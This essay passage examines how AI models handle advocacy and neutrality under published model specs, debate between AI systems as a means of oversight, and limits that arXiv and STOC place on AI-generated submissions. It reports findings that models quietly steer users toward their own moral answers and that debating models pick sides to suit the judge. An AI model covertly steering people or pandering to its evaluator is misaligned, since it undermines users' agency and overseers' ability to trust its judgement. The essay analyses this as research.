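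The constitution gives Claude a different role when nobody has asked for advocacy. Askell and colleagues compare this role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on both sides of deep divisions. By default, Claude should offer balanced information in neutral wording, and it should generally not volunteer opinions on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a view it does not hold, in terms that the view's supporters would accept.

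Anthropic calls the constitution its final authority on Claude's character, but adds that Claude's behaviour may not always match it and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Moral advice is one place to check for a mismatch, because Pradhan and colleagues found that current models tend to steer users towards the models' own answers on moral questions without saying so.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised it around five values. Two of them bear on persuasion. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A one-sided essay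 could serve a person's agency if they asked for it, or damage it if they merely came across the essay.

The previous Spec had more specific rules, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists several of them. The model should take an objective point of view, present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and not lie. It should not help with the targeted manipulation of political views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so these rules are probably still a fair guide.

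OpenAI explained that under that earlier version, both users and the companies that build products on its models could override most of the guidelines. This makes sense for a debate-training app, whose users want an opponent that never concedes. But the user of another company's chatbot may not know that the company has told it to favour one side.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether models treat political requests evenly. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and had one of Anthropic's own models compare the two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the sides alike in 94% of pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%, though all three models are now old. A similar test could cover moral questions, but someone would have to decide which positions should be paired, since few people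 would want essays for child labour to be as good as essays against it.

### The power to turn everyone away

Developers also decide which positions a model will refuse to argue. Some refusals are easy to defend, such as declining to write a case for murdering an ethnic minority. An accused person needs a lawyer because the state is threatening their liberty, but nobody has a comparable right to an essay. An essay posted online may also lack the opposing lawyer and judge present in a courtroom.

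The difficult cases for refusal are moral disputes in which both sides have serious supporters. The cab-rank rule stops a barrister from turning down a client on either side, even though the client could usually find another barrister. When a developer decides that its model will not argue for a position, the model refuses in every conversation. Suppose the popular models would help residents write in favour of a new prison but would not help neighbours object to it. The neighbours could still write their own letters, but the council would receive fifty polished submissions from one side and five rough ones from the other.

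A model that refuses to argue for only some positions can also influence people who never wanted an essay. They may decide that a position is indefensible because the model would not defend it, just as a famous barrister's refusal to take a case could count against the defendant.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that Claude's constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's own legitimate decision-making processes, above the businesses that use the model and their customers. Barristers could not write the cab-rank rule case by case, and an outside regulator can discipline them for breaking it. A developer, however, writes and interprets its own rules and can revise them. Publishing those rules at least lets outsiders compare them with what the model does.

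A developer could also favour one side without any refusals, by having the model add more caveats to the other side's essays or give that side slightly weaker arguments. Users would find this much harder to notice than a refusal. Pradhan and colleagues found hardly any lean in assigned arguments, but they did not measure the quality of the reasons.

### Two AI debaters and a judge

The easiest remedy for a one-sided case is to have another model answer it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate between AI systems as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The researchers hoped that lying in a debate would be harder than exposing a lie, so a judge could pick the honest side without being an expert.

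In an influential 2024 test by Akbir Khan and his colleagues, judges answered two-choice questions about stories they had not read. Two AI debaters with access to the text argued for opposite answers and could quote from it. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Weaker AI models acting as judges chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 48% with no help.

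In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues moved on to claims about which people already have strong views. People with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about Covid-19 judged whether factual claims about it were true. Each judge first recorded an opinion and a level of confidence. In the debate version, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either one. In the consultancy version, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which might be wrong.

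Judges who heard a debate were about ten percentage points more accurate than those who had a single consultant. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 5 for sceptics, whose starting beliefs made the truth unwelcome. When the researchers later added claims about climate change, the advantage of debate ranged from 4 to 10 points.

Debate can outperform a single consultant more easily than it might seem. A judge who knows nothing about a claim might go along with the consultant 70% of the time. If the researchers assign the consultant the true answer in half of the cases, the judge is right in 70% of those and 30% of the others, which averages 50%. A more persuasive consultant does not change that average, because the judge gains as much accuracy in one half as they lose in the other. A debate does better than 50% if the truth has even a small advantage.

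The experiment therefore compares two opposed advocates with one unopposed advocate. A model that gave its own honest answer would be a harder baseline to beat, and might do better than either setup on well-documented medical facts. Debate is more useful when nobody can be sure a single adviser is honest.

Debate also seems to help most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Zachary Kenton and his colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. On questions about a text that only the debaters could see, judges did better with a debate than when they answered alone. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed. Many moral disputes are more like these tasks, because the judge already knows what happened and has to decide how much each consideration matters.

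Researchers could count mistakes in all these tests because the questions had known answers, but moral questions have no answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), María Victoria Carro and her colleagues tried debate on subjective questions. They first recorded which answer each model favoured, then had the models debate before an AI judge with an assigned personality. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that would suit the judge rather than the one they had favoured. They were more persuasive when they argued for the answer they had favoured. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage.

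The effect of speaking second is fairly easy to deal with by having both debaters write at once or running the debate in both orders. The effect of the model's own preference is harder to remove. If two copies of the same model debate euthanasia, the copy arguing for the answer the model already prefers may win because of that preference. The judge would then absorb the model's opinion from what looks like an even contest. The two copies are also likely to overlook the same considerations, since they have the same training.

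In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen had models discuss who was to blame in 1,000 everyday personal quarrels taken from an internet forum. When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most about 3% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When they answered in turn, the order in which they spoke strongly affected their verdicts.

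Neither study asked whether people judge moral questions better after hearing an AI debate. Researchers could test this without knowing the correct answers by checking whether people who had heard a debate understood the opposing view better, or whether their conclusions changed less when they later read more about the subject. They could also compare AI debaters with people who sincerely disagree, since assigned critics seem to make groups think less hard than sincere ones do.

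### Limits on volume

Writing that is easy to produce can also overwhelm readers, as it has in science. Researchers post papers on the website arXiv, usually before peer review. The site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and its volunteer moderators could no longer keep up. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast people can produce papers.

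On 1 October 2026, in what it calls a stopgap, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three awaiting a decision at once. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending in many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). arXiv still permits authors to use AI if they disclose it.

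Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Because October has an extra day, the daily average rose by only about 1%. Submissions had been growing by almost 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to tell whether the limit slowed the growth or had no effect.

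Such a limit might achieve little, for two reasons. It doesn't restrict the number of submitters, so 21,000 people sending two papers each would produce October's total without breaking it. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors take turns.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of a limit, arguing that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to its volunteers' free time when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a careful author loses a slot whenever a moderator wrongly rejects a paper. A limit on numbers does treat a productive scientist like a spammer, as she says, but moderators' attention was already scarce, and without a limit the people who sent the most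 papers were using up most of it.

arXiv had already tightened its rules for the papers that most resemble pure argument. About a year earlier it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, unless they had first passed peer review. It blamed a flood of low-effort AI text. A position paper needs no experiment or proof, so a model can produce one almost immediately, and the same is true of a moral essay.

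A limit per person also works only if a site can tell people apart. arXiv requires an account, and since January 2026 new authors have needed an established author to endorse them. On most social media sites, anyone who reached a limit could open another account. Limits on length are easier to enforce there. They also seem to matter more in a single conversation, since AI systems lost most of their lead over champion debaters when they had to keep their messages as short as the debaters'.

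### A person who can explain the text

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has both limited the number of papers and tested their authors. *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI tools now let people produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. These people might then be unable to answer basic questions at their talks.

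For its 2027 meeting the organisers adopted these rules as an experiment:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- All authors must be human, and they are fully responsible for the contents.
- Papers are public and carry their authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must disclose any substantial use.

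Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject even a technically strong paper because its talk is poor. Authors can use AI to prepare slides and organise the talk, but one of them must appear on screen and present it.

The limit of five submissions per author did not keep the total down. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The limit affects few authors, and it does not deter people from submitting for the first time.

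STOC may even have added to arXiv's record, because it required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the STOC deadline of 2 November. Submissions to arXiv rose by 1,789 from September to October. Many of the STOC papers would have gone there anyway, so the requirement probably explains only part of the rise.

It is too early to know whether the videos work, because STOC will not announce its decisions until 1 February 2027. A recording is a weak test of understanding, because an author could rehearse an explanation that a model had written, and a viewer cannot interrupt to ask why a step follows. Reviewers also do not have to watch it. A live interview would be much harder to fake, but 1,665 interviews of 20 minutes each would take 555 hours.

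Even a perfect test would show only that an author understands a paper. In mathematics that is nearly enough, since other people can check the proof. Someone could pass the same test on a moral essay without believing it, as a good barrister could. But an author who understands the essay can say, when asked, which objections it leaves out, and can be publicly embarrassed for hiding them. Avasthi's post about arXiv is a modest example of taking responsibility for AI text. She discloses at the top that she complained at length to Claude, had it organise her complaints into a draft, and then argued with it and revised the parts she disagreed with.
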